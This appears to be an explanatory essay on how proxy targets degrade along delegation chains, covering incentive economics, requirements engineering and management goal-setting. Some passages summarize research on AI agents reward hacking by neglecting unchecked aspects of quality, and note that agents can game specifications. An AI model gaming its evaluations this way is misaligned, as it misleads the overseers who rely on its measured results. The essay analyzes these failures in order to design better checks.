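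A better test is to change what people do. The director could give one team more time for diagnosis and have another answer faster, then compare how these changes affect the score and how they affect solved problems. Companies may already weigh similar concerns when choosing measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which analyses car dealership managers' contracts, finds that firms appear to tie the main bonus to the best available measure, judged by its risk, distortion and openness to manipulation.

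### Four hops of 20 degrees

The same geometry applies to a chain. Suppose each of the support desk's four hops turns the target by 20°, an invented figure. One hop alone leaves 88 percent of the ideal surplus. The surplus left after all four depends on the direction of each turn.

If the errors are unrelated and the work has many different aspects, each turn is roughly at right angles to the earlier ones. The cosines multiply, so the final angle is about 39° and 61 percent of the surplus survives. If all four turns go the same way, the final angle is 80°, and the surviving share falls to 88 percent after one hop, 59 after two, 25 after three and 3 after four. The third hop therefore loses far more than the first. If two turns undo the other two, the workers' target points straight at the owner's goal again and nothing is lost.

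All this assumes that the owner, who knows the final angle, sets the strength of the workers' bonus. In practice, the workers' immediate superiors often set it. Suppose the team leaders choose the bonus that yields the most surplus by their own measure. That measure is only 20° from the workers' target, so they choose a strong bonus. If all the arrows have the same length, the owner receives a share of the ideal surplus equal to cos β × (2 cos θ − cos β), where β is the angle between the team leaders' measure and the workers' target, and θ is the angle between the owner's goal and that target.

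| Direction of the four errors | Final angle | Owner sets the bonus | Team leaders set the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel out | 0° | 100% | over 99% |
| Unrelated | 39° | 61% | 58% |
| All the same | 80° | 3% | −56% |

In the last row, the company would be better off with no bonus. The workers' extra effort costs more than it contributes to the goal, because the team leaders set a bonus more than five times as strong as the owner would. They do this in good faith, since the bonus is worthwhile by their own measure.

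The support desk looks more like the last row than the middle one. Each level replaced its target with something quicker to observe. Cancellations take months to observe, surveys take days, and closing times take hours, so all three steps are biased toward speed. A designer should look for such a shared bias and choose a lower target with the opposite bias, such as the share of tickets that customers don't have to reopen. The owner should also cap the share of pay that can depend on any one measure, and set a lower cap for longer chains.

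### What happens to whatever the target omits

In the models so far, the principal can weaken the reward. This isn't possible with a machine that simply maximizes its objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a goal that depends on several attributes of the world, and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the agent's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the agent could raise its score by reducing it a little more.

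Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and quality, and no score can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises at first and then falls.

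Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that for every level of value, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded (compact). Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds.

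In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a lower limit on the omitted attributes may prevent serious harm. Suppose the goal is the sum of two attributes, x and y, that can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes only x ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but raises it slightly if both start at 2, although the condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies fail for such goals too.

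Neth's Actual Balance condition holds when some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves things worse than before. An owner can test for this in a few minutes by imagining a desk that replies instantly but never diagnoses anything. If today's desk is better, then pushing closing times down far enough will do harm. The owner can't tell from this test when the harm will occur, because the result covers only the end of the process, and how fast the process runs depends on the optimization pressure.

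Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant or revising the objective at regular intervals. Neth replies that both remedies require a lot of measurement, and that the proxy was used because measurement was difficult. A more modest rule is to stop optimizing the proxy when things get worse and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether the true goal is rising or falling, which can still be hard to get if the effects are delayed.

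*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) combines the omitted attributes with Holmstrom and Milgrom's limited effort and applies the result to AI agents. An agent has a fixed budget of computation, and its evaluators check only some aspects of quality. The alignment gap, a number between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent always spends too little on unchecked aspects, and Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is structurally inevitable.

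The size of the effect depends heavily on the gap. Suppose two aspects matter equally, only one is checked, the evaluation weights it correctly, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With a gap of 0.5, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the checked aspect, and with a gap of 0.1, it spends 55 percent. This example contradicts the paper's claim that an agent overinvests in a checked aspect only if the evaluation gives it too much weight. Here the weight is correct, and the agent overinvests because it neglects the other aspect.

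Wang and Huang also expect evaluation to fall behind as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. If a fifth of all pairs interact, there are 19 aspects to check with 10 tools and 196 with 40. Evaluators who check one aspect per tool then cover 53 percent of the aspects with 10 tools and 20 percent with 40. A single evaluator that reads the whole record of a task might cover many aspects at once, so the work need not grow this way. Still, the possible interactions are a reason to check how an agent passes results from one tool to the next, as well as whether it uses each tool correctly.

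### Supervision and collusion

A longer chain also needs people to supervise the supervisors. Williamson took the loss at each level as given, and Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to derive it from the way supervisors work. In their model, a supervisor divides their time among subordinates and sometimes catches one slacking, and the firm then docks that person's pay. The supervisors' own superiors watch them in the same way. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) reviews this model and later ones.

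Nothing in this model limits the size of the firm. Suppose an owner supervises ten workers, each of whom works 80 percent of the week, produces $80 and costs $50. The profit is $300, while an owner working alone would produce $100. The owner then turns the ten into supervisors. They also work 80 percent of the week, so each can watch eight people as closely as the owner watched ten. The 80 new workers produce $6,400, the wage bill for all 90 employees is $4,500, and profit rises to $1,900. Another level raises it to $14,700. The same arrangement works at every level, so profit keeps growing as long as the first crew earns the owner more than working alone would.

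The result reverses if employees know when someone is watching. They then work only at those times, so supervisors have to put in as many hours as the people below them, and the owner's working week limits the whole firm. This is a reason to check at unpredictable times. Qian (1994) restored a limit by assuming that each supervisor's slack directly reduces the firm's revenue, but Mookherjee points out that nothing in the model justifies this assumption. All of these models also concern only how much people work, so a team that closes worthless tickets all week would pass every inspection.

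Supervisors can also side with the people they supervise. Tirole (1986) considers a worker whose task is easy in some weeks and hard in others. In an easy week, the worker can slow down and pretend the task was hard, so the owner has to pay extra to get full effort. A supervisor sometimes finds proof that the week was easy, which would let the owner avoid the extra pay. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it. If the worker gains $200 when the proof stays hidden, the worker would be willing to pay the supervisor up to $200 to hide it.

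The owner can respond by paying the supervisor at least $200 for the proof, and by weakening the worker's incentives so that less is at stake. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, collusion then costs the owner nothing. A cautious supervisor will want extra pay because their income depends on whether proof turns up, so profit falls and the worker usually works less hard. Even a very cautious supervisor can be worth hiring, because they will gladly report evidence that a week was hard, which helps the worker.

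At the support desk, team leaders don't need a bribe to stay quiet when workers close unsolved tickets, because those closures also raise the leaders' own scores. The designer should therefore reward team leaders for reporting faults, and the reward should exceed what they lose on their own target by doing so.

### Paying through an intermediary

Sometimes the intermediary also decides what to pay the level below. Suppose a repair is worth $100 to the owner. Only the contractor knows what the repair will cost, and everyone else considers any cost from $0 to $100 equally likely. If the owner deals directly with the contractor, the best offer is $50. The contractor accepts half the time, so the owner's expected profit is $25.

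If an intermediary hires the contractor and keeps the difference, the owner still offers $50, but the intermediary offers only $25 because it wants a margin too. The repair then happens one time in four, and the owner's expected profit is $12.50. With two intermediaries, it happens one time in eight, for an expected profit of $6.25. Each added intermediary halves the chance of a repair and the owner's expected profit, even though nobody misunderstands the goal. Economists call this double marginalization. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) derives bounds on the loss for one intermediary in a crowdsourcing market and leaves longer chains to future work.

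In this example, the owner could avoid the loss by promising the intermediary the full $100 for each repair and charging $25 in advance for the contract. The intermediary would then keep whatever was left after paying the contractor, and so would offer the contractor $50, just as the owner would. The owner would again make $25. But the intermediary would lose the $25 if the contractor refused, and many people can't or won't accept such a contract.

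Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) found general conditions under which delegation loses nothing. The owner must sign the contract with the manager before the manager talks to the subordinate. The owner must observe the revenue, and either what the manager pays the subordinate or what the manager personally produces. The manager must be indifferent to risk and able to bear a loss. If the manager also does some of the work and has private costs, the owner should pay the manager only a fraction of the division's profit. When those costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the fraction is one half.

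McAfee and McMillan (1995) examined what happens when managers can't bear losses. Each level then collects an *information rent*, a payment above its costs that it gets because it knows something its superior doesn't. A manager who knows both their own costs and their subordinate's collects rent on both, so the rents grow from level to level. Mookherjee thinks this case better describes managers inside firms, and that lossless delegation is more plausible for large, well-funded contractors, for example in defence. Even there, a manager who receives only part of the profit may be tempted to overpay a subordinate in return for a secret kickback.

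Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, identify exactly what an owner can achieve by restricting the offers an intermediary may make. The owner can reach any outcome that would be possible by dealing with everyone directly, as long as the person at the bottom would still take part and report truthfully after learning what the intermediary knows. In one application, an organization whose purchasing division likes to spend too much does best to cap the division's expected spending and leave it free below the cap. In another, a seller loses nothing by using a reseller, provided the contract links the resale price to the wholesale price and the seller agrees to buy back unsold goods.

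These results favour setting limits in advance over approving each decision, and they also suggest which work to delegate. In a model where the manager knows everyone's costs, Mookherjee finds that delegation can help when subordinates' tasks complement each other, but hurts when they are close substitutes, because a common manager suppresses competition between them. An owner might therefore let one manager run the diagnosis and repair teams, but deal directly with two rival suppliers of the same service.

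Much of this applies only partly to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues list several things a supervising agent can't see, including what its sub-agents have read and most of the reasoning behind their answers. But a sub-agent doesn't usually demand extra payment for revealing this information, so information rents probably matter most where people or companies are in the chain.

### Managers judged only by managers

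There is an informal argument that looking successful can help middle managers' careers more than solving problems does. The workers at the support desk see whether a fix works, and the owner sees whether the company makes money. The director reports to the owner, and the team leaders direct the workers. Only the support desk manager has managers both above and below, so this manager's career depends on the opinion of someone who also knows the work only from reports. A chain with four hops has one such manager, and a chain with six has three. If companies promote those who are best at looking successful, the problem should get worse over time.

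The argument has no formal model behind it, and it does not apply to every hierarchy. In the Book of Exodus, Moses is worn out from judging every dispute and appoints judges over groups of ten, fifty, a hundred and a thousand people. They settle the easy cases and send the hard ones up, so everyone in the hierarchy still judges real disputes. Most managers, by contrast, direct other people's work instead of doing a harder version of it. But a company can do something similar by sending the hardest tickets up the chain, so that the manager and the director each have to solve a few every week.

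## Breaking a goal into subgoals that add up to it

A weaker bonus limits the harm that a bad target can do, but it doesn't improve the target. Engineers who build aircraft and spacecraft need good lower-level targets, because a sensor can't act on an instruction like "land safely". They break the top-level requirement into smaller ones, level by level, until a single part or team can meet each one. At every level, they also try to show that the smaller requirements add up to the larger one, which nobody at the support desk did.

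### Arguing from the parts to the whole

The logic behind this method comes largely from the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. In their terms, summarized in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a *requirement* describes how the customer would like the world to be. A *domain assumption* describes how the world is regardless of what anyone builds. A *specification* describes what the machine must do, in a form someone can implement directly. Jackson (1997) adds in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification should let the builder work without knowing anything more about the world. A worker told to close every ticket within a day is in the builder's position, so whoever wrote that rule had to think about customers beforehand.

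The requirement, the assumptions and the specification fit together if

specification + assumptions ⊨ requirement.

The sign ⊨ stands for "entails", which means that whenever everything on the left is true, the requirement is also true. The statements on the left must also be consistent, because contradictory statements entail anything. According to Zave, the framework makes it possible to say exactly when the work on requirements is complete.

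*From Worlds to Machines*, by the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde, illustrates the argument with an automatic handbrake. The brake should release when the driver wants to start. Software can't observe what a driver wants, so the designers have it release the brake when the engine speeds up. For this to work, the engine must speed up when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner comes on, so on a hot day software that meets its specification could release the brake although nobody intends to drive.

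Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar mistake may explain an Airbus A320 accident in Warsaw. The braking logic seems to have relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane moves along the runway, but they don't turn when they skid on a film of water.

Engine speed and turning wheels are proxies, and in both cases the mistake was to assume that the proxy always occurs together with what it stands for. Engineers who use this method still rely on proxies, but they have to write such assumptions down, where others can challenge them.

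### Splitting a goal until someone can meet it

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, work through the emergency cooling of a nuclear power plant. They find the goal above each statement in the plant's description by asking *why*, and the goals below it by asking *how*. One goal is to start the emergency system, safety injection, when and only when the plant is losing coolant. They split this into an instruction to start the injection when and only when water pressure is low, and a claim that pressure is low when and only when the plant is losing coolant.

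The plant should not start the injection during a normal start-up or cool-down, even if pressure is low, so the goal needs an exception. But the control software can't tell whether the plant is starting up, and a goal can only go to an agent that can observe and control what the goal mentions. A human operator therefore gets two buttons, one to block the injection and one to reset it, and is assumed to press them at the right times.

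Then they write down the opposite of their assumption and look for ways it could come true. For example, the operator might block the injection at the wrong moment or forget to reset it. For each of these *obstacles*, they assess how likely and how serious it is and choose a remedy, such as an additional requirement.

### The support desk on paper

We can write the existing chain of targets as the same kind of argument. Meeting a target achieves the one above it only if the claim linking the two is true.

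| Target | What it should achieve | Linking claim | Who refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed within a day | High scores | Customers whose tickets close within a day give high scores | The customer with the lost invoices |
| High scores | Few cancellations | Customers who give high scores stay | Customers who liked a polite reply but still can't use the program |
| Few cancellations | Problems solved | Customers who stay have no unsolved problems | Customers who stay because switching is a nuisance |

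The problem appears only when someone has to argue that meeting the lower target is *enough* to meet the higher one. Asking "why?" would not have revealed it, because each level has a sensible answer. The workers close tickets quickly to please customers, and the company pleases customers to keep them. The claims linking these targets are true of many customers, which is why the correlations looked good, but they must be true of all customers for the lower target to entail the higher one. Writing the claims down also shows that a subgoal is missing, because nobody is responsible for making sure the answers work.

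To repair the chain, the owner could start with a requirement that someone can check, such as "a customer who has a problem can work normally again within five days". It might have three subrequirements:

- Within one day, a worker solves the problem or passes it to a developer.
- Within three more days, the developer repairs the fault.
- Within one more day, the worker confirms with the customer that the repair works, and only then closes the ticket.

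These need further assumptions, for instance that the developers have time for the work and that customers report their problems. Some customers don't, so the owner must either limit the requirement to reported problems or add a subgoal for finding unreported ones, perhaps by monitoring error messages. Breaking the goal down also shows that the one-day rule went to people who couldn't have met the owner's goal alone, because a fault like the lost invoices needs a developer.

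### Dividing up an allowance for error

The five days in this example are a small *budget*: the engineer divides a total that the parent requirement allows among the children. When the total is an allowance for random error, the parts don't simply add up. Suppose a telescope may typically point up to 5 arcseconds off its target (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If the mount and the guiding sensor cause independent errors of 3 and 4 arcseconds, the combined error is

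√(3² + 4²) = 5 arcseconds.

The two teams can then work separately, and the telescope will meet its requirement if each team stays within its share. If the mount's error grows to 4, the total rises to about 5.7, and someone has to reduce the error elsewhere to compensate. Cutting the larger error helps more. With the original errors of 4 and 3, reducing the 4 to 3 brings the total down to 4.2, while reducing the 3 to 2 brings it down only to 4.5. Independent errors along a delegation chain add up by the same rule, and in both cases the rule fails if the errors share a cause. If heat bends both parts of the telescope in the same direction, for example, the total can reach 7.

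When a goal is a percentage, its subgoals must also share the failures it allows. If each of the support desk's three steps succeeds for 95 percent of tickets, the desk might solve only 85 percent of problems, because the failures could all fall on different tickets. To guarantee 90 percent, the three steps' failure rates must add up to at most 10 percent. Van Lamsweerde notes that arguments about such percentages are much harder than ordinary ones and that engineers have few tools for them.

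A budget also requires a known formula that connects the parts to the whole. The formula comes from geometry for the telescope and from the calendar for the five days, but there is no formula for calculating solved problems from closing times.

### Links in both directions

Engineers record links from each requirement to its parent and its children, a practice called *traceability*. They can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody is working on, and up to find requirements with no parent, which someone then has to justify or delete. For example, if the support desk's rule that every reply must include the customer's contract number has no parent, it may be left over from an old billing system, or it may serve a real need that nobody wrote down. The links also show what to revisit when an assumption fails. The director's target for cancellations, for instance, assumes that customers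 can leave when they are unhappy, so it needs revisiting if the company introduces annual contracts.

Gotel and Finkelstein studied requirements traceability among more than 100 practitioners in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994). They found that most problems blamed on poor traceability arose from the stage before the specification existed. Practitioners had trouble tracing requirements back to their sources.

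A complete set of links shows where a requirement came from, but not whether it and its siblings are enough to achieve their parent. The one-day rule can be traced, link by link, to the owner's goal, so anyone who checked only the links would approve it.

For this reason, engineers check the finished result twice. *Verification* compares it with the specification, and *validation* compares it with the need. A script can verify that the support desk meets the one-day rule by counting late tickets, but validation requires someone to phone customers a week later and ask whether the program works. The desk would pass verification but fail validation. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, finds that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the field, so whoever phones the customers should know the product well enough to recognize a repair that won't last.

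### A sentence that never reached the software

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the atmosphere, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission, and its review board reported its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't rule out other causes, but it had little doubt that the software had shut down the engines too early, when the lander was about 40 metres above the ground.

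Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the movement usually set off a brief false signal. The software was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, but to guard against false signals, the system requirements stated that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a figure later changed to 40.

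The software specification included all of the touchdown requirements except that sentence. The board thought this was partly why the software treated two "contact" readings in a row as a touchdown even at high altitude, and kept that result in memory. At 40 metres, the software checked for stuck sensors. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check. Because the sensor had passed and a touchdown was already stored, the software shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour). In two later tests on a lander built for a 2001 mission, the unfolding legs produced false signals long enough to cause the same shutdown both times.

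Several checks could have caught the error. According to JPL's board, the software tests compared the program with its written requirements, so they didn't cover a missing requirement. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who probably knew about the false signals, wasn't at the code reviews. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the spacecraft's legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. The technicians fixed the wiring but didn't repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, more than 50 senior experts listed the ways it could fail, including an early touchdown signal, but the builder's account of the software reassured them. The project had about half the money of the previous Mars lander, and many key areas had only one engineer.

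The fault was discovered after the loss, during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down later anyway. Adding one line of code fixed the problem.

Traceability links would have exposed the omission only if they had been fine enough to track individual sentences. All three system requirements for touchdown sensing were linked to requirements in the software specification. The missing sentence was part of a longer system requirement, and the specification included the rest of that requirement. A search for system requirements with no linked software requirement would therefore have found nothing. It is safer to give each sentence its own number and link.

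The sentence also didn't mention false signals, so a programmer reading it would have had to guess its purpose. The instruction to read the sensors early was meant to keep the computer's workload steady, because sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions. This reason was sound but unrelated to landing, and without the early readings the software would never have registered the false signal. A requirement that serves some other purpose can be fully justified and still need checking against the requirements around it.

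### Parts that look for loopholes

The lander's sensors gave false signals by accident, and would have done so under any specification. But workers and AI agents can game a specification, so they may routinely exploit a gap that accidents would rarely expose.

When people or AI agents are under pressure, it is therefore better to judge an obstacle by how bad it would be if it happened every time than by how often it has happened so far. Suppose that before the one-day rule, workers closed one ticket in a hundred with the problem unsolved because they had misunderstood the customer. An engineer who knew only that rate might reasonably accept the risk. But once closures count toward a target, a worker can close every ticket without solving the problem, so the old rate no longer predicts how often this will happen.

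Error budgets have the same weakness. They assume independent errors, but workers who face the same deadline tend to take the same shortcuts. Van Lamsweerde recognizes part of the difficulty. His framework treats people as components whose behaviour nobody can enforce, and it calls assumptions about them *expectations*, which may need special measures such as written procedures. Such a measure doesn't help with the invoice ticket, because the worker who closes it unsolved is following the written procedure.

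### When a computer checks every split

In August 2026, a team of AI agents broke a goal into tens of thousands of subgoals that added up to the whole goal. The goal was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can verify each step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, but nobody had written a complete version that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents running its Claude model wrote one in eleven days, using 29,511 intermediate theorems. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities.

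The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project, according to Anthropic. They succeeded after moving to a platform that *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly may submit a *proof-sketch*, which proves the theorem on the assumption that certain smaller statements are true. Lean checks that the theorem follows from these statements before anyone has proved them. Each statement then becomes a separate task, and an agent can prove it or split it again. When the last open statement has a proof, the platform marks everything above it as proved.

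A proof-sketch is the same kind of argument as the one for the handbrake, except that Lean rejects it if the parts don't add up. Lean's checks also make bad subgoals much less dangerous than at the support desk, where workers can meet a bad target perfectly. The agents sometimes wrote false statements, but other agents usually caught them before work began. On the last day, one false statement got past a reviewer who had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. Even if nobody had noticed, the agents would only have wasted time, because they couldn't have found a valid proof of a false statement.

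The platform compared each proof only with the statements directly below it. These checks could miss a circular argument, in which A depends on B and B depends on A. The team therefore recompiled everything as a single project and confirmed that the final theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A checker can contain errors too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of the same theorem appear correct. Anthropic had also run its proof through nanoda, a separately written checker, which accepted all of it. A single bug is much less likely to let an error through two independent checkers.

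In November, the run with 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher's guidance or the special platform for keeping track of the work. But Zhang and colleagues gave those agents 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that already had proofs, so part of the splitting was done in advance. The agents still used Lean to check their work.

The proof is correct, but it is hard to read and maintain, much as the models of omitted attributes would predict for qualities that a checker ignores. In Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all lines are copies. Moving to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 19 percent of the files.

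### Why most goals have no such checker

Few goals can be stated exactly in one line, as Fermat's Last Theorem can. Even in mathematics, a formal statement can miss what its author meant. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that judged only about 43 percent of proved statements faithful to the intended meaning. On their platform, a person therefore has to approve the main goal, the definitions and the most important milestones. An AI agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. A manager could similarly test a target by asking someone who doesn't know the goal what they would do if given only the target.

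Most goals also depend on facts about the world. Van Lamsweerde and Letier split goals using formally proven patterns, so an engineer can be sure that the goal will be met if the instruction is followed and the claim about the cooling system is true. But no proof can establish that pressure falls whenever the plant loses coolant. Someone has to learn that by observing the plant, and it may stop being true when the plant changes.

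Finally, Lean checks the proof itself, while an owner usually receives a report of the work. A worker who marks a ticket "confirmed with the customer" may not have called anyone, and the owner can find out only by contacting some of the customers.

Without a checker, people have to search for counterexamples themselves. The person who set the target is poorly suited to this because they already find the argument convincing. It is better to ask someone who didn't help write it, as well as the workers who will be given the target, since the workers know best how to close a ticket without solving the problem.

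## Setting targets level by level in a human organization

Companies have long tried to give people a say in the targets they receive. In *The Practice of Management* (1954), Peter Drucker proposed *management by objectives* (MBO), in which a manager and a subordinate agree on the subordinate's objectives, and the subordinate then checks the results against them and corrects course. Companies have since adopted several other procedures for passing targets down, which differ mainly in who may change a target and what depends on meeting it.

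### From self-control to targets from above

Drucker wanted objectives in every area that affects a business's survival, and he listed eight, including profitability, innovation, workers' attitudes and public responsibility. According to Levinson's (1972) summary of the proposal in *Management by Objectives*, a manager's objectives should also cover what their unit can expect from other units. The support desk manager's objectives, for example, would include how quickly the developers repair faults. Under the proposal, managers should get the results so that they can control their own work, and superiors shouldn't use the results against them.

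George Odiorne, a student of Drucker's, promoted a more mechanical version. Superior and subordinate still set goals jointly, but the superior also uses the measured results to judge the subordinate. Levinson objected that subordinates usually had little choice in practice and that their goals were "merely subsidiary definitions" of their superior's. He also expected whatever was measured to get most of the attention, so that the job would become narrower and faster as the objectives rose. Levinson offered no data, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model later gave a reason to expect the same shift in attention.

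A long chain makes this drift hard to avoid. Suppose the director has promised the owner 10% fewer cancellations and calculated that satisfaction scores must rise by five points. If the manager argues for three, the director has to break the promise or find the other two points elsewhere. By the time the discussion reaches the workers, both the director and the manager have made promises, so little is left to negotiate.

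### Hoshin kanri, scorecards and OKRs

*Hoshin kanri*, which Japanese manufacturers developed in the 1960s, postpones those promises. Top management proposes a few priorities for the year. Each level replies with what it could contribute and what it would need, and the level above revises its proposal until both can accept it, an exchange called *catchball*. If the director proposes faster replies, the manager might answer that most cancellations follow unrepaired faults, so a developer would help the desk more than a deadline would. This answer passes information about the goal up the chain, which is one way to keep the carry-over factor under 1.

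The *balanced scorecard*, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992, deals with omissions instead. It adds measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth to the financial ones, so that executives can see when profit rises at the expense of something else. But each added measure is still a proxy, and someone has to decide how much it counts. If the director's bonus depends mostly on one of twelve measures, the other eleven do little to prevent such trade-offs.

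*Objectives and key results* (OKRs) come directly from MBO. MIT Sloan Management Review's *With Goals, FAST Beats SMART* traces them to Intel, where Andrew Grove adopted Drucker's idea in the early 1970s. John Doerr, who had worked there, later refined the system as an investor and introduced it to Google. An objective briefly describes what someone wants to achieve, and a few metrics or milestones, called key results, show progress toward it. The article suggests treating key results as hypotheses about what will achieve the goal. Treated this way, they resemble the linking claims between the support desk's targets, except that the team tests them by experience.

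Google publishes every employee's goals internally, so a worker could compare a one-day rule with the company's goals without going through a manager. It also keeps goal attainment separate from pay and performance reviews, and expects people to achieve 60 to 70 percent of their key results on average. When a bonus requires 100 percent, employees have a reason to propose easy targets. In the typical organization among more than 400 surveyed, nearly two-thirds of managers would advise a new colleague to play it safe.

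The evidence for these procedures is thin. The same article reports that customers of BetterWorks made over 90 percent of more than 600,000 goals public, but this shows only that people are willing to share their goals. BetterWorks also sells goal-setting software and has funding from Doerr. Tanilkan, Knutsen and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Use and Effects of Goal Hierarchies*, found many case studies of such systems but little empirical evidence that they serve their purpose. The frameworks usually have no method for linking the goals at one level to those at the next. The paper cites one organization that struggled to write OKRs that were coherent across levels.

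### Two reviews of MBO

Rodgers and Hunter (1991) reviewed 70 studies of management by objectives (MBO). Productivity rose in 68 of them, with a mean gain of over 40 percent, according to OpenStax's *Management by Objectives*. The average gain was 56 percent where top management was strongly committed to MBO and 6 percent where it was not. But *Studies in MBO Effectiveness* (Kondrasuk, 1981), which reviewed 185 studies, found that support for MBO was weaker in studies with more rigorous designs. Results from the five well-controlled experiments tended to suggest that it was ineffective.

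Both reviews can be right, because most of the studies only compared productivity before and after the program. Hunter, Jensen and Rodgers (2014), in *The Control Group and Meta-Analysis*, write the observed change as

X = R + E,

where R is the effect of the program and E the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime. A control group, here a similar organization without the program, provides an estimate of E. By their count, only 6 of the 70 studies in the 1991 review had one, and 5 of 71 in Kondrasuk's. Suppose output per worker rises by 40 percent after a company introduces MBO, but by 25 percent at similar companies without it. A before-and-after study credits MBO with 40 percent and a controlled study with 15. So productivity may really have risen in 68 of 70 cases even if MBO contributed little.

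Hunter and Rodgers, who also wrote the 1991 review, think reviewers can work around the missing control groups. A reviewer can average the change in whatever control organizations exist, including those from studies of other management programs, and subtract it from the average change in the organizations that had a program. This assumes that organizations with and without a program don't differ systematically. That seems doubtful, because a company is more likely to try a new program after a bad year, and a better year often follows a bad one even without a program.

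The gap between 56 and 6 percent is similarly hard to interpret. Executives who champion MBO may also buy better equipment or replace weak managers in the same years. But if MBO works only under some conditions, five experiments could easily have taken place under the wrong ones, and Kondrasuk concluded that its value depends on circumstances. According to OpenStax, programs tend to do better in their first two years, in the private sector, and in organizations that, unlike a support desk, have no direct contact with customers.

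Productivity is also itself a proxy, and in an MBO program it may be nearly the same measure as the target. Better research designs would not solve this problem. If the support desk set objectives for closed tickets and each worker closed 40 percent more, a study could count this as a success even if none of the additional tickets were solved. A control group wouldn't help, because workers without the target would have no reason to inflate their counts, and the inflation would look like a productivity gain from the program.

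Profit is harder for workers to inflate. Terpstra and Rozell (1994), in *The Relationship of Goal Setting to Organizational Profitability*, found that companies that used goal setting were more profitable, although profitable companies may simply have more time for it. The evidence that targets change behaviour is much stronger. According to *With Goals, FAST Beats SMART*, more than 500 studies have replicated the finding that specific, ambitious goals improve performance. Compared with telling people to do their best, such goals raise an average performer to about the 80th percentile. Because people respond strongly to targets, a bad target can do a lot of damage.

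### How many people know the goal

An intermediary who doesn't know the goal can't judge whether a target still serves it. Donald Sull of MIT and colleagues tested whether managers in 124 organizations knew their company's priorities. Only 28 percent of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could list three, according to *No One Knows Your Strategy* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The test was lenient, since most companies had three to five priorities and each person could name up to five. In the typical company, 51 percent of the top team could list three, but only 22 percent of the executives who reported to them could. The share fell more gradually at lower levels.

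If every level lost the same proportion as the first, fewer than 10 percent of the next level would pass. The actual decline is gentler, which suggests that Williamson's constant loss poorly describes how knowledge of strategy spreads. The article's simpler explanation is that members of the top team take part in the discussions that shape the strategy, and their direct reports don't. At the support desk, the owner should therefore first check whether the manager knows why the director wants higher scores.

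Asking managers whether they understand the strategy is an unreliable way to find out. At one technology company, 97 percent of senior leaders said they clearly understood its priorities, but only a quarter could list three of the five, and a third couldn't list any. Among 69 survey items, the best predictor of a correct answer was how consistently managers explained why their team's priorities mattered to both the team and the company. Only half of the executives just below the top team said their boss did this. This is a correlation, but trying such explanations takes little effort.

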